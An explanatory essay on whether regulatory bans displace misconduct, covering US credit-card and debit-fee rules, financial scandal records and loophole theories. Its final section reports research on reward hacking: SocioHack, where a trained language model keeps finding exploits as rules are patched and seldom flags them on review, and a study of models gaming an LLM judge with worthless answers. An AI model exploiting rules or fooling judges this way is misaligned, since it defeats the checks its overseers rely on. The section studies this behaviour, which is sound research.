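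Banks charged an over-limit fee when a purchase took a customer's debt above the credit limit. Under the Act, they could charge it only if the customer had opted in, and the fee could not exceed the amount over the limit. Late fees had often been about $40. The Act's rules generally capped them at $25, or $35 if one of the customer's previous six payments had also been late. Banks also had to give 45 days' notice of a rate rise. With some exceptions, they could not raise rates in an account's first year or apply a higher rate to existing debt unless the customer was 60 days behind.

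The fees had fallen mainly on people with poor credit. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, calculated what customers paid before the Act as a share of their average balance. Those with credit scores below 620, which indicate a high risk of default, paid 20.6 percent a year in interest and another 23.3 percent in fees. Banks' profit on these customers was 7.9 percent of balances, compared with 1.6 percent on customers overall.

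### Why the money was likely to reappear

Critics compared fee limits to a game of Whac-A-Mole, and even some supporters worried that lenders would adjust other rates and fees to compensate. Economists call this a waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two situations in which banks should recover the whole fee through other charges. If competition has already driven the total price down to cost, a bank that loses a fee must raise another price or lose money. If customers notice every charge, they care only about the total, so a bank that had already chosen the most profitable total will restore it. A limit can therefore lower the total only if competition is weak and customers overlook at least part of the fee.

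Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run, and every customer pays an advertised price plus a $20 penalty fee. The bank has some market power and attracts 140 − p thousand customers, where p is the price they notice, in dollars. If they overlook the penalty fee, the bank's profit in thousands of dollars is (p + 20 − 100)(140 − p), which is highest when p is 110. Once the law bans the fee, profit is (p − 100)(140 − p), which is highest when p is 120.

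| Market | Advertised price, before and after the ban | Total price, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition holds the total to cost | $80, then $100 | $100, then $100 |
| Market power, customers notice the fee | $100, then $120 | $120, then $120 |
| Market power, customers overlook the fee | $110, then $120 | $130, then $120 |

Even in the last row, the bank recovers half of the $20. Each customer is now less profitable, so the bank has less reason to attract more of them with a low advertised price. But it does not try to recover the full $20 because, unlike a manager who must meet a profit target, it has no fixed total to reach.

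Losing a $20 fee affects a bank's pricing in the same way as a $20 rise in its costs, so the amount it recovers depends on how much of a cost increase it normally passes on to customers. Credit card lenders may not pass on much. *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (Nelson, 2025) cites 1991 research by Lawrence Ausubel, who found that card lenders passed on only a limited part of changes in their own borrowing costs.

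### What happened to fees, interest and lending

Agarwal and colleagues used a federal bank regulator's monthly records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest card-issuing banks. They measured how consumer cards changed relative to small-business cards, which the Act did not cover. A simple comparison of prices before and after the Act would have been unreliable because the economy was recovering from the financial crisis. Most banks issued both kinds of card through the same division, checked the same personal credit scores and held the owner personally liable for the debt. Fees, interest and lending on the two had followed parallel trends before the Act.

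The table shows fees as a yearly percentage of the average balance and the estimated effect of the Act once all its limits were in force.

| | Credit score below 660: before | Effect | 660 or above: before | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-limit fees | 3.8 | −3.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Late fees | 5.9 | −1.5 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| All fees | 14.7 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.5 |

The saving was about $58 a year per account in the lower group and $8 in the higher one. Across both groups it came to 1.6 percent of balances, or $11.9 billion a year when applied to the $744 billion that Americans owed on credit cards in early 2010.

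Over-limit fees fell almost to zero as soon as the opt-in rule took effect. Banks mostly kept approving purchases above the limit but stopped charging for them. Customers paid late about as often as before, but the usual late fee fell from $40 to $25. Part of this saving then disappeared. Banks seem to have given everyone a clean record in August 2010, and as customers missed payments again, banks could charge a higher fee of $35. By November they were charging $35 more often than $25.

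The study found no matching rise in other charges. The best estimate of the change in interest charges was about zero, and other fees did not increase. Banks had the most freedom to set rates on new accounts, but among low-score customers, interest on these accounts rose by only an estimated 0.17 percentage points. Replacing the lost fees would have required a rise of 5.3 points. Average balances and credit limits showed no clear fall. Higher interest rates normally discourage borrowing, so the lack of a clear fall in balances also suggests that banks had not raised rates much.

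The estimates are less precise than the headline result implies. At the 95 percent confidence level, the study rules out only a rise in interest that recovered more than 61 percent of the fees lost from low-score customers, so banks could have recovered half the money. The estimate for the number of new accounts is even less precise, and its margin of error includes a fall of nearly half. The data end in December 2011, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that banks might later have invented new kinds of fee.

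They attribute this to weak competition between card issuers and to customers overlooking the penalty fees. They thought it unlikely that banks had held rates down for fear of further regulation. The industry's main lobby group was arguing at the time that the Act had raised interest charges, and banks that kept rates low were undermining that argument.

To make customers notice a cost, the Act also required monthly statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years. The share of customers paying about that amount rose by only 0.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that this saved at most $57 million a year in interest, about 1/200 of what the fee limits saved.

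### Borrowers who lost

Prices can rise for some customers and fall for others even when the average change is zero. Nelson studied this using records from 17 to 19 card issuers. Before the Act, about half of all accounts with borrowing had at least one discretionary rate rise each year, and afterwards almost none did. Banks had used these rises partly to charge more to customers who turned out to be riskier than expected from their credit scores. Without them, banks had to charge more similar rates to safe and risky customers with the same score.

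Nelson modeled the market to estimate who gained and who lost, leaving out the effects of the recession. Prices fell for riskier customers but rose for many safer ones with low scores. Among subprime borrowers (those with scores below 660), more than 30 percent of the safest now faced prices higher than they were willing to pay. As some of them stopped borrowing, the remaining customers were riskier on average, which pushed prices up further. This resembles target displacement in criminology, because part of the burden moved from one group to another.

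Customers as a whole still gained at every level of credit score. The average price borrowers paid fell, and Nelson put the one-time benefit at roughly $600 for each subprime customer and over $1,000 for others. Some of this benefit came out of lenders' profits, and some from protection against a rate rise if a customer's finances worsened. The gains depended on how much banks had been charging above cost, a margin of more than 40 percent for the typical subprime customer. With much lower margins, the same restrictions could have left customers worse off.

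Some unregulated charges also rose. In *Credit Card Pricing* (2012), Bar-Gill and Bubb explain that banks relying on fees that customers overlook can be expected to respond to a ban by raising other overlooked prices. That would be their nearest unblocked strategy. Sarin reports some evidence that they did this with the interest rate on cash withdrawals, but the increase was slight.

A more serious objection is that banks may have responded before the Act, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had proposed similar rules a year earlier, in May 2008. Sarin describes research by Vikram Jambulapati and Joanna Stavins suggesting that banks became much more likely to close accounts after that proposal, although the recession may have been the reason. The legal scholar Todd Zywicki called the failure to consider this earlier response a fatal flaw in the work of Agarwal and colleagues,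 whose main sample starts only in April 2008. Their comparison with small-business cards partly answers the objection on prices. If banks had raised rates on consumer cards because of the proposal, and not on small-business cards too, a gap between the two should have opened during 2008. The researchers found no such gap.

### The debit card cap

Congress restricted another source of bank income in 2010, with very different results. When a customer pays by card, the shop pays the customer's bank an interchange fee. The Durbin Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Federal Reserve to limit this fee for debit cards. The Fed capped it at 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Sarin estimates that the cap cost these banks about $6.5 billion a year.

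The share of large banks offering free checking accounts fell from nearly 60 percent before the cap to less than 20 percent afterwards. The average monthly fee rose from about $3 to more than $7. Customers could avoid the fee by keeping a minimum balance, but the average minimum rose from $920 to $1,265, so the fees fell mainly on poorer people. Smaller banks, which were exempt from the cap, made no similar change, so the cap probably caused the increase.

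Estimates of how much the banks recovered vary widely. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech that put it at about 30 percent of the lost revenue. Sarin puts it at nearly 60 percent, based on research with Vladimir Mukharlyamov. One version of that research, *The Impact of the Durbin Amendment on Banks, Merchants, and Consumers*, reported that banks had recovered all the lost revenue. In the published version, *Price regulation in two-sided markets*, Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2025) claim only that banks recouped "a significant portion" of their losses.

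Besides raising account fees, banks reduced debit card rewards, which fell by 0.25 percent of spending according to Wang's *Regulating Competing Payment Networks*. They also promoted credit cards, whose interchange fees had no cap. In the 2022 version of their paper, Mukharlyamov and Sarin judged that the growth of credit cards had reduced merchants' savings and might have eliminated them.

Supporters had hoped that shops would pass their savings on to customers. In a survey of merchants a year later, 1.2 percent had done so, 21.6 percent had raised prices and 77.2 percent had changed nothing, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Unanticipated Costs and Consequences of Federal Reserve Regulation* (2025). Some merchants had no savings to pass on, because the cap became the standard fee for small purchases. Vending-machine operators' fees more than tripled. More recent research,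 summarised in NBER's *Who Ultimately Pays Credit Card Interchange Fees?*, found that the debit card cap mainly benefited people who paid by credit card.

### What separates the two cases

The best estimates are that banks recovered almost nothing after the CARD Act and 30 to 60 percent after the Durbin Amendment. The true difference could be smaller, because the CARD Act study's results are also consistent with a recovery of up to 61 percent.

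Part of the explanation is that the laws left different prices free to rise. The Durbin Amendment limited one fee and did not limit account charges. The CARD Act limited several charges, including the later interest rate increases that banks might otherwise have used to replace lost fees. But banks could still set opening interest rates and annual fees as they liked, so they had other ways to replace those fees.

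Sarin puts more weight on what customers notice. People choosing a credit card compare interest rates and tend to ignore penalty fees, so a bank that replaced its penalty fees with a higher interest rate would drive away more customers than the fees had. Merchants, by contrast, were well aware of interchange fees, which were often their largest operating cost after wages.

This account is incomplete, because account holders ended up paying for the debit card cap even though they had never seen the interchange fee. Banks had used that fee to fund free accounts, and once the fee was capped, many of those accounts no longer covered their costs. Credit card issuers had kept more of their penalty fees as profit, so they still wanted their customers after losing those fees.

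A rule on overdrafts offers a further test. From 2010, banks could charge overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday debit card purchases only if the customer had opted in. Banks' income from account charges fell by 14 percent in the following year. The rule covered small banks as well as large ones, and the small banks were free to raise monthly fees to compensate, but did not. This fits Sarin's theory, since most people who overdraw do not realise it. However, some banks had less income to replace because they talked customers into opting in. TCF, a midsize bank, asked customers whether they wanted their card to keep working as it did and counted a yes as consent. It signed up 66 percent of them, compared with an industry average of 16 percent for existing accounts.

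The large banks' first response to the debit card cap also shows how much it matters whether customers notice a price. Several banks, including Bank of America, proposed a $5 fee for each month in which a customer bought something with a debit card. The law allowed this, but customers were outraged and the banks dropped the plan. They kept the higher monthly account fees, which customers with enough money in their accounts never had to pay.

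## What a long record of scandals can and cannot show

Each of the five financial cases covered a few rules over a few years. A broader argument against bans is that they must fail, because governments have outlawed one kind of financial misconduct after another for centuries and scandals still occur. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) has compiled a long record of such scandals. It is a private body, created after an official British review in 2015, in which banks, investors and large companies work to improve conduct in wholesale markets.

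### Two centuries of cases

FMSB (2018) sorted 390 misconduct cases from 26 countries, dating back to 1792, into 25 patterns. FMSB's *Behaviour-pattern Conduct Analysis* (2022) added newer cases and shortened the list to 19 types in six groups.

| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | 5 | Cornering a market: buying enough of a commodity to dictate its price |
| Circular trading | 3 | Wash trading: buying and selling with no real change of owner, to make a market look busy |
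| Misuse of inside information | 2 | Trading on confidential news |
| Reference price influence | 4 | Distorting a benchmark such as Libor, once the main reference for interest rates |
| Improper order handling | 4 | Front running: trading ahead of a customer's order |
| Misleading customers and markets | 1 | Spreading false information |

Some schemes recur more than a century apart. In 1814 Charles de Berenger landed at Dover disguised as an officer and announced that Napoleon was dead. He and his accomplices had already bought British government bonds, which they sold when the price rose. In 2013 James Craig imitated the Twitter accounts of two financial firms, posted false news about companies and bought their shares after the price fell. Gerry Harvey, then the FMSB's chief executive, compared the two schemes in a 2017 article for the Association of Corporate Treasurers and wrote that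 a genuinely new ploy is "reasonably rare". Wash trading goes back at least to a boom in American railway shares in 1908. In 2020 it allegedly made up most of the trading on Coinbit, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange.

The FMSB's explanation is that lawmakers usually act after a problem appears, while markets change quickly. This matches one premise of the nearest unblocked strategy argument, that people who write bans describe the cases they have already seen.

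But a short list of patterns also gives some reason for optimism about rules. An American judge wrote in 1971 that only human ingenuity limits the methods of manipulation. If that were true, regulators could never finish banning them. If 19 types really cover two centuries of misconduct, a broad rule against each type might cover most future schemes too. The case against de Berenger helped establish the offence of conspiracy to defraud, which is so general that prosecutors used it two centuries later against Thomas Hayes, a trader accused of manipulating Libor. (The UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in 2025.)

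Broad rules already exist, however, and misconduct has continued under them. According to the FMSB, about three-quarters of the British regulator's recent sanctions against markets businesses were based on general principles. A broad rule makes it harder to escape on a technicality, but like Germany's general ban on tax abuse, it does little unless someone notices the offence.

### What the record leaves out

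The number of patterns depends partly on how the researchers sorted the cases. Harvey counted 26 in 2017, and the FMSB's two studies counted 25 and 19. Broad categories also make repetition almost certain. Any future scheme that involves lying to investors will fit under "misleading customers and markets", however original it is.

Repetition also doesn't show how often something happens. Suppose bans worked so well that each country had only one attempt to corner a market per century. Across 26 countries and 225 years, there would still be nearly 60 attempts, enough to fill a book and make the bans look useless.

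The FMSB drew on cases that authorities had brought, so its collection omits misconduct that nobody discovered and misconduct that a ban prevented. For example, Congress banned onion futures in 1958, after two traders cornered the Chicago market in them earlier that decade. The ban is still in force, so there has been no legal American market in onion futures to corner since, and a list of scandals cannot show any corners the ban prevented. Later corners and squeezes in cattle, wheat, copper and cocoa are not evidence that the ban pushed traders into other markets, because traders were already manipulating other markets before it. Harvey's list includes cases in soybeans, silver, butter and eggs in the 1940s.

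Markets have also grown, so the number of offenders can rise even as the share of firms that cheat falls. If 5 percent of 1,000 firms cheat, there are 50 offenders. If the number of firms later rises to 20,000 and only 1 percent cheat, there are 200.

Changes in detection can distort the record just as badly. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* used confidential records from several large multinational companies and found that public enforcement statistics greatly understate serious misconduct inside firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Cost of Doing Business* (2020) reports that American financial institutions flagged more suspicious transactions each year in the 2010s, and that consumer complaints and whistleblower tips rose too. Misconduct may have increased, but people may also have become more willing to report it.

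The same research found more repeat offending by public companies. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, the law review version, suggests that this is because repeat offenders received smaller fines than other offenders, despite being much larger. If so, the penalties may have been too weak to change what the companies wanted to do, whether or not the rules were too narrow.

### Estimating the offences nobody caught

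When a regulator catches fewer offenders, either fewer firms are offending or more are getting away with it. Ashton, Burnett and colleagues (2018), in *Has the financial regulatory environment improved in the UK?*, tried to separate these explanations. They began with the equation

n = (1 − ω)ρN

Here N is the number of regulated firms, ω is the share deterred from offending, ρ is the probability that the regulator catches an offender, and n is the number caught. Suppose a regulator supervises 50,000 firms and catches 150. If it catches 10 percent of offenders, 1,500 firms have offended. The next year it catches only 100. If that is 25 percent of offenders, their number has fallen to 400, but if it is 5 percent, their number has risen to 2,000.

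The researchers estimated ρ with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose an ecologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 100 fish caught have marks, each catch probably took about a tenth of the fish, so the lake holds about 1,000.

For financial firms, a capture is a penalty or other enforcement action. The researchers recorded each firm's history as a row of ones and zeros, so a firm caught in the first and third of four years has the history 1, 0, 1, 0. Let φ be the probability that a firm remains catchable from one year to the next, and suppose φ and ρ stay constant. Once the firm has been caught in the first year, the probability of the rest of its history is

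φ(1 − ρ) × φρ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ρ)]

The final zero could mean that the firm has closed or stopped offending, or that the regulator has missed it, and the part in square brackets covers both possibilities. The researchers looked for the values of φ and ρ that best fitted all the histories together.

Ashton and colleagues compared Britain with Australia, which had a similar legal system and had changed its financial regulation less. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and included 1,389 British and 266 Australian firms. British authorities caught an average of about 166 offending firms a year from 2006 to 2010 and 116 a year from 2011 to 2016. The Australian average rose from 10 to 20. They found no statistically significant change in Britain's detection rate relative to Australia's, so they attributed the fall in British cases to stronger deterrence.

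That conclusion is less secure than it seems, because the study failed to find a change in detection but could not rule out a large one. Only 21 Australian firms had offended in more than one year, which left little information for the comparison. The study's best estimate was that the odds of detection in Britain fell by about 42 percent relative to Australia, with a margin of error from a fall of almost 90 percent to a near-tripling. If Australian detection had stayed the same, a 42 percent fall in Britain would more than account for the 30 percent drop in cases, even with no improvement in deterrence.

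Ashton, Burnett and colleagues (2021), in *Known unknowns*, reached the same conclusion without the Australian comparison. They estimated that the yearly chance of catching a known offender again, more than a year after its previous capture, rose from 10 percent before 2011 to 25 percent afterwards. These are upper limits for offenders in general, because firms that regulators never catch are presumably harder to detect. If detection improved while cases fell, fewer firms must have been offending.

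This evidence is stronger, but what it shows depends on why firms are caught again. Regulators can recapture a firm only if it reoffends, so more frequent reoffending would also raise the estimate. Closer supervision of firms with a record would raise it too, even if regulators became no better at finding new offenders. Without a comparison country, the study can't separate the effect of new rules from the effects of changes in the industry's culture or in press coverage.

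Both versions also exclude 135 enforcement notices about people who had provided financial services without being regulated. A seller who left the regulated sector and carried on illegally would therefore disappear from the count. The studies offer some evidence that misconduct fell among regulated British firms after 2010, but they do not test whether any of it moved elsewhere.

### Kane's cycle of avoidance and re-regulation

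The economist Edward Kane used the term "regulatory dialectic" for his theory of why regulation and avoidance keep following each other. A rule stops a bank from doing something profitable, so the bank develops a close substitute that the rule doesn't cover. Supporters of the rule then press for regulation of the substitute, and the bank looks for another way around. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, Kane (2011) described this cycle in terms borrowed from Hegel. Regulation is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis, which becomes the next thesis.

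Kane (1981) also argued, in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, that bank managers adapt to change faster than regulators do. When technology and markets change quickly, avoidance therefore comes sooner and the official response later.

His main example was the limit on the interest American banks could pay depositors, which was below market rates for much of the period from 1966 to 1979. Money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, were exempt. The first opened in 1971, and savers moved large sums into them. Congress began phasing out most of the limits in 1980, but banks could not pay interest on businesses' current accounts until 2011.

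Jacewitz, Pogach and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Life Cycle of Bank-Sponsored Money Market Funds*, tested whether this remaining ban had led banks to set up their own funds for large customers. Banks' share of the market for one type of institutional fund rose from 0.7 percent in 1987 to about half within a decade. Banks that relied more on business deposits had more to lose from the ban and were more likely to enter. Each extra percentage point of assets funded by such deposits raised the likelihood of entry by about 5 percent. Higher market interest rates should have made the ban more costly to banks, but rates had no clear effect on when banks entered. Jacewitz and colleagues call this surprising, and suggest that even the lowest rates of the period were far enough above zero for the ban to matter.

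In 2008 investors rushed to withdraw from money market funds, and the government had to guarantee them. New rules then made it more expensive for banks to support their funds, and in 2011 banks gained the right to pay interest on business accounts. From 2010 to 2013, banks were more likely to close their funds than other sponsors were. Sponsors also moved towards funds that held government debt.

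Jacewitz and colleagues classify both responses as a new round of circumvention. But a bank that closes a risky fund and offers an ordinary account is doing roughly what regulators wanted, and government funds were safer than the funds they replaced. If circumvention includes every response to a rule, no evidence could count against the theory. The later part of this history fits a change in incentives better, because banks had less reason to run a substitute once they could pay interest openly.

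Regulation may not drive most financial innovation, either. *Regulatory Competition and the “Generic” Financial-Services Firm* (Kane, 1991) named technological change as the main force breaking down the boundaries between financial markets. A new product can weaken an old rule even if nobody designed it to.

### When a working rule hides the reason for it

Jehiel and Newman (2009), in *Loopholes*, attribute the cycle to what rule-makers know. In one of their examples, California required motorcyclists to wear helmets, riders strapped them to their arms, and the state rewrote the law to specify the head. In another, Lincoln Electric paid typists by the keystroke, and one spent her lunch breaks hitting the same key with her free hand. The company switched to fixed wages and close supervision, which removed the reward for useless keystrokes instead of patching the rule as California had.

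In both examples, the rule-maker learned of the exploit because someone used it. When a contract prevents an exploit, rule-makers can't learn of it this way. In Jehiel and Newman's model, new employers don't know whether a certain kind of cheating is possible, and they observe a few earlier workers before writing a contract. They can see whether those workers cheat, but not whether a safeguard is stopping them.

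Suppose a contract without safeguards earns the employer 100 if cheating is impossible and nothing if it is possible. A contract with safeguards costs more to run and earns 80 either way. The employer should drop the safeguards only if the chance that cheating is impossible is above 80 percent. Suppose cheating is possible, but everyone initially believes there is a 70 percent chance that it is impossible.

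Each new employer observes one earlier worker and adds safeguards if that worker cheats. If the worker doesn't cheat, the employer can't tell whether cheating is impossible or safeguards prevented it. In the model's steady state, half of all contracts have safeguards, so even when cheating is possible, an employer would see none half the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing no cheating raises the employer's estimate that cheating is impossible from 70 percent to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 82 percent, which is just high enough for the employer to drop the safeguards. If cheating is possible, the employer's worker then cheats, and anyone watching learns that the safeguards were needed.

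The share of employers who make the mistake of leaving the loophole open falls from 50 percent with one observation to about 38 percent with two and 16 percent with ten. If employers look only at the present, the whole population can swing between strict and lax contracts, because newcomers who arrive in a strict period see no cheating. The swings die down if employers also look at earlier periods.

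Excessive caution can persist for the same reason. If employers initially saw only a 60 percent chance that cheating was impossible, seeing one honest worker would raise it to 75 percent at most in this example. Everyone would keep the safeguards even if cheating were impossible, and nobody would find out that they were wasting money.

### What the two theories predict

| | Kane | Jehiel and Newman |
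|---|---|---|
| What returns after a ban | A close substitute that the ban does not cover | The same exploit, once a rule-maker drops the safeguard |
| When it returns | Sooner when technology and markets change quickly | After a period with little visible cheating |
| Where it appears first | Among those who lose most from the ban | Where rule-makers have not seen the exploit used |
| What would weaken the cycle | Less reason to avoid the rule | Better knowledge of past cheating |

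Kane's theory predicts displacement, while in Jehiel and Newman's simplest model a ban works as long as it stays in place. The two effects can also occur together. When the model is extended to include several ways to cheat, closing one loophole reveals the next, so contracts become more complicated until someone returns to a simple one and the cycle restarts.

The FMSB's cases do not show which theory is right. Wash trading on a cryptocurrency exchange might come from traders whom regulators had driven out of older markets, as Kane would expect. It might equally come from newcomers using an old trick on an exchange with weak safeguards. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow the traders and check whether anyone had relaxed the rules beforehand.

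Jehiel and Newman modelled private contracts in which the rule-makers have no shared public record of past cheating. Financial regulators have one, so the cycle should be weaker for them if they consult it. A regulator tempted to repeal a rule because nobody has broken it for years can at least use the FMSB's collection to look up what people did before the rule existed, even if the collection doesn't measure how common misconduct is.

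## A language model trained against rules that are patched after every exploit

Financial records rarely show how one firm responds to a series of bans while everything else stays the same. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated such a series in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a language model to score highly under a set of rules, patched the rules whenever it found an exploit, and continued training it.

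The simulation, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real rules, including airline ticket conditions and an SEC rule on share trading by company insiders. From each of these, the researchers removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes. The last 20 put the same loopholes in fantasy settings, such as a magical academy, where knowledge of real institutions is less useful.

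The removed amendments serve as an answer key. If the model finds an exploit that a real amendment later blocked, it has rediscovered a problem that the rule-makers eventually noticed.

### The training loop and the reward

The main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its instructions were to score highly but not to look for loopholes, and they included the rules, the ways to gain and lose points, and all the patches so far. In each round the model wrote six plans in ordinary language.

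A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the part of society. It matched each plan to actions on a fixed list, worked out the consequences and awarded points. The model in training had no access to the list or the rules for the consequences. Gemini also turned each successful exploit into a written patch for the next round. A standard run lasted ten rounds, or 60 plans.

The reward for a valid plan was R = η + q. The first part, η, was 1 if the plan beat the highest score so far and 0.5 if it did not. The second part, q, ran from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank among the valid plans in its round. A plan that broke a patch earned nothing. Suppose the record is 100 points and the model writes four plans:

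| Plan | Points | Breaks a patch? | η | q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | No | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 90 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 40 | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 300 | Yes | 0 | None | 0 |

The average reward is 0.875, so training makes plans like A and B more likely and plans like C and D less likely.

This reward encourages the search for new exploits because it gives extra points for beating the record. The ranking keeps the search going even when no plan can beat the record. If patches cut the points for A, B and C by 90 percent, A scores 12 but is still the best valid plan, so its reward falls only from 2 to 1.5. A human cheat might give up once the gain no longer justified the effort of searching. The model's reward doesn't account for that effort, and an honest plan wins only if it scores more points.

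### What the model rediscovered

Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that used the same number of plans but left the model unchanged. The table shows the percentage of amendments, or of the equivalent fixes for planted loopholes, that at least one exploit matched.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fantasy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with patches | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
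| Repeated prompting, with patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| All plans written at once, no patches | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

Under the real rules, 90.85 percent of the exploits that the trained model found matched an amendment, compared with 79.32 percent for repeated prompting. Four other models trained in the same way found exploits matching between 46 and 52 percent of the amendments, so the behaviour is not limited to one model.

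The 61.25 percent figure does not measure displacement, however, because nearly three-quarters of it was in place before a patch could have pushed the model towards other exploits. The first successful exploit in each real rule system already matched an average of 44.37 percent of the amendments, since one plan can combine several tricks. In the airline system, a single plan matched nine amendments out of ten.

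The comparison with repeated prompting also overstates the effect of training. The two methods differed by 18 points overall, but they already differed by 12.5 points on the first exploits they found. If those exploits came in the early rounds, training had little time to produce the difference. The untrained model also matched fewer amendments when it saw patches than when it wrote all its plans at once without them. Patches may therefore suppress exploits in an optimizer that doesn't learn from its successes, although the two ways of prompting the model differ in other respects too.

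The model may also have remembered some of the real loopholes, which lawyers and journalists have written about for years. Training had no clear advantage on the planted loopholes, which the model could not have read about. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that training showed no clear advantage there because each system had one main loophole and little remained to find afterwards. They also found that results on the invented rules were more than 15 points better after training on the real rules than after training on the invented rules themselves. This suggests that the model learned something general about finding loopholes, but the figure comes from the best of several saved versions.

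In his newsletter *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) called the high scores "totally unsurprising" because the tasks mostly test ability, with some moral ambiguity added. That fairly describes the rediscovery result, but ordinary safeguards did little to restrain that ability. The model often refused when researchers asked it outright to find a loophole, but almost never refused when they asked for a high score. When they asked it to review the exploits it had found in training, it flagged only 37 percent of them.

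### The drug patent example

The best example of successive patches comes from American generic drug law. A company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can automatically delay approval of the competing drug for up to 30 months. Companies used to obtain several delays for the same drug. The model's first exploit used this loophole, and the patch allowed only one delay per drug, the same change Congress made in 2003.

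The next patches limited settlements in which the original manufacturer pays a competitor to delay its product. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 2013 that such deals could be challenged under antitrust law. Later patches covered minor reformulations that extend a drug's protection and the practice of moving patients to a new version before a generic arrives. Congress has considered bills against some of these practices but had not passed them by 2026.

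The match is suggestive, but it involves only two completed reforms, which would fall in the right order half the time by chance. The model may also have read about all of these practices. Or companies and the model may both have begun with the most profitable exploit, since the exploits patched first in the run were also the most valuable. Liu and colleagues call the match a tendency and do not expect it in every case.

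### Larger penalties and narrower searches

The scoring rules included penalties, which the researchers set before training. A social media plan, for example, lost 10 points if the platform removed a post and 100 if it suspended the account. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed the share of amendments that the model eventually matched.

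An exploit that stays within the letter of the rules may never trigger a penalty, in which case making penalties 20 times larger has no effect. A larger penalty also affects the reward only if it changes how plans rank against one another or against the record. The measure counts an exploit as found even if the model used it once and then dropped it. The result is therefore good evidence that larger penalties did not prevent discovery, but it does not show how often the model kept cheating.

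The researchers also tested defences that restrain the training process, using three rule systems on insider trading, corporate tax and bankruptcy. Without these defences, the model matched 70% of the amendments on average. The most effective defence was lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies, which reduced the average to 57%. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour or periodically resetting part of what it had learned made little difference.

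The drop to 0.57 reflects falls of 0.1 in two of the systems and 0.2 in the third, and could be partly chance. In the insider trading system, temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave results of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, with no consistent trend. Liu and colleagues describe their tests of defences as preliminary and do not rule out an effective defence.

### A hundred rounds of patching

Ten rounds might be too few for patches to catch up, so the researchers extended five of the runs to 100 rounds.

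| Rule system | Distinct exploits | Patches | Round with the highest score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that exploits kept accumulating until the end. This shows only that the search had not stopped, because a running total can't fall. Some of the later exploits were old ones reworded, so the 64 exploits used fewer than 64 different mechanisms.

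The scores support a more favourable view of patches. In most of the systems, scores peaked early and then declined, and many later exploits scored little. In the last round, no plan passed in four of the five systems, and 17 percent passed in the airline system, which is consistent with one plan out of six. Patches seem to have reduced what the model could gain from exploits without ending its search for them. If scores are a fair guide to harm, the patches partly suppressed it. But one round is a small sample, and with dozens of patches in force, some of the rejected plans may have been honest.

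None of the runs trained the model without patches, so the effect of patching on training remains uncertain. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made a comparison of this kind with a much smaller model. They trained it on mathematics problems, with a second language model as judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or a bare assurance that the answer is correct. Before training, the researchers calculated each exploit's exposure, which is the number of rewards it can be expected to earn per training step:

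exposure = responses per step × share using the exploit × chance that the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, an exploit that appears in 4 percent of them and fools the judge 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 6.1. One that appears in 1 percent and succeeds 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the model should adopt it later, even though each attempt is more likely to succeed. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first to do so had the highest exposure.

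Lyu and colleagues then repeated four runs with one exploit blocked. In two, they blocked the exploit the model had adopted first. The model adopted another exploit instead, and cheating began only 10 and 20 steps later than before, in runs of 300 steps. Each repeat used the same starting model, judge and random seed as the original run, so this is clearer evidence of displacement than SocioHack provides. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that fooled the judge most often, and the model adopted the same exploit as before.

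No exploit with an exposure below about 1.9 took hold in the main runs, so a ban that left only exploits below that level might have worked for at least 300 steps. The researchers had taught the model the exploits beforehand, and a model without this preparation adopted none of them. The next exploit only has to be one that the model already tries fairly often and the judge often accepts. It need not resemble the banned one, although the term "nearest unblocked strategy" suggests that it would.

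### One model as society and judge

In SocioHack, Gemini awarded the points, wrote the patches and decided whether an exploit matched a real amendment, so a flaw in its judgement could affect both the training and the results. People checked two of these tasks. On 100 pairs of exploits and amendments, Gemini agreed with the final human verdict 93 times, while the two initial human reviewers agreed with each other 83 times. In a separate check of 64 plans, people accepted Gemini's reading of the actions in about 90 percent of their judgements.

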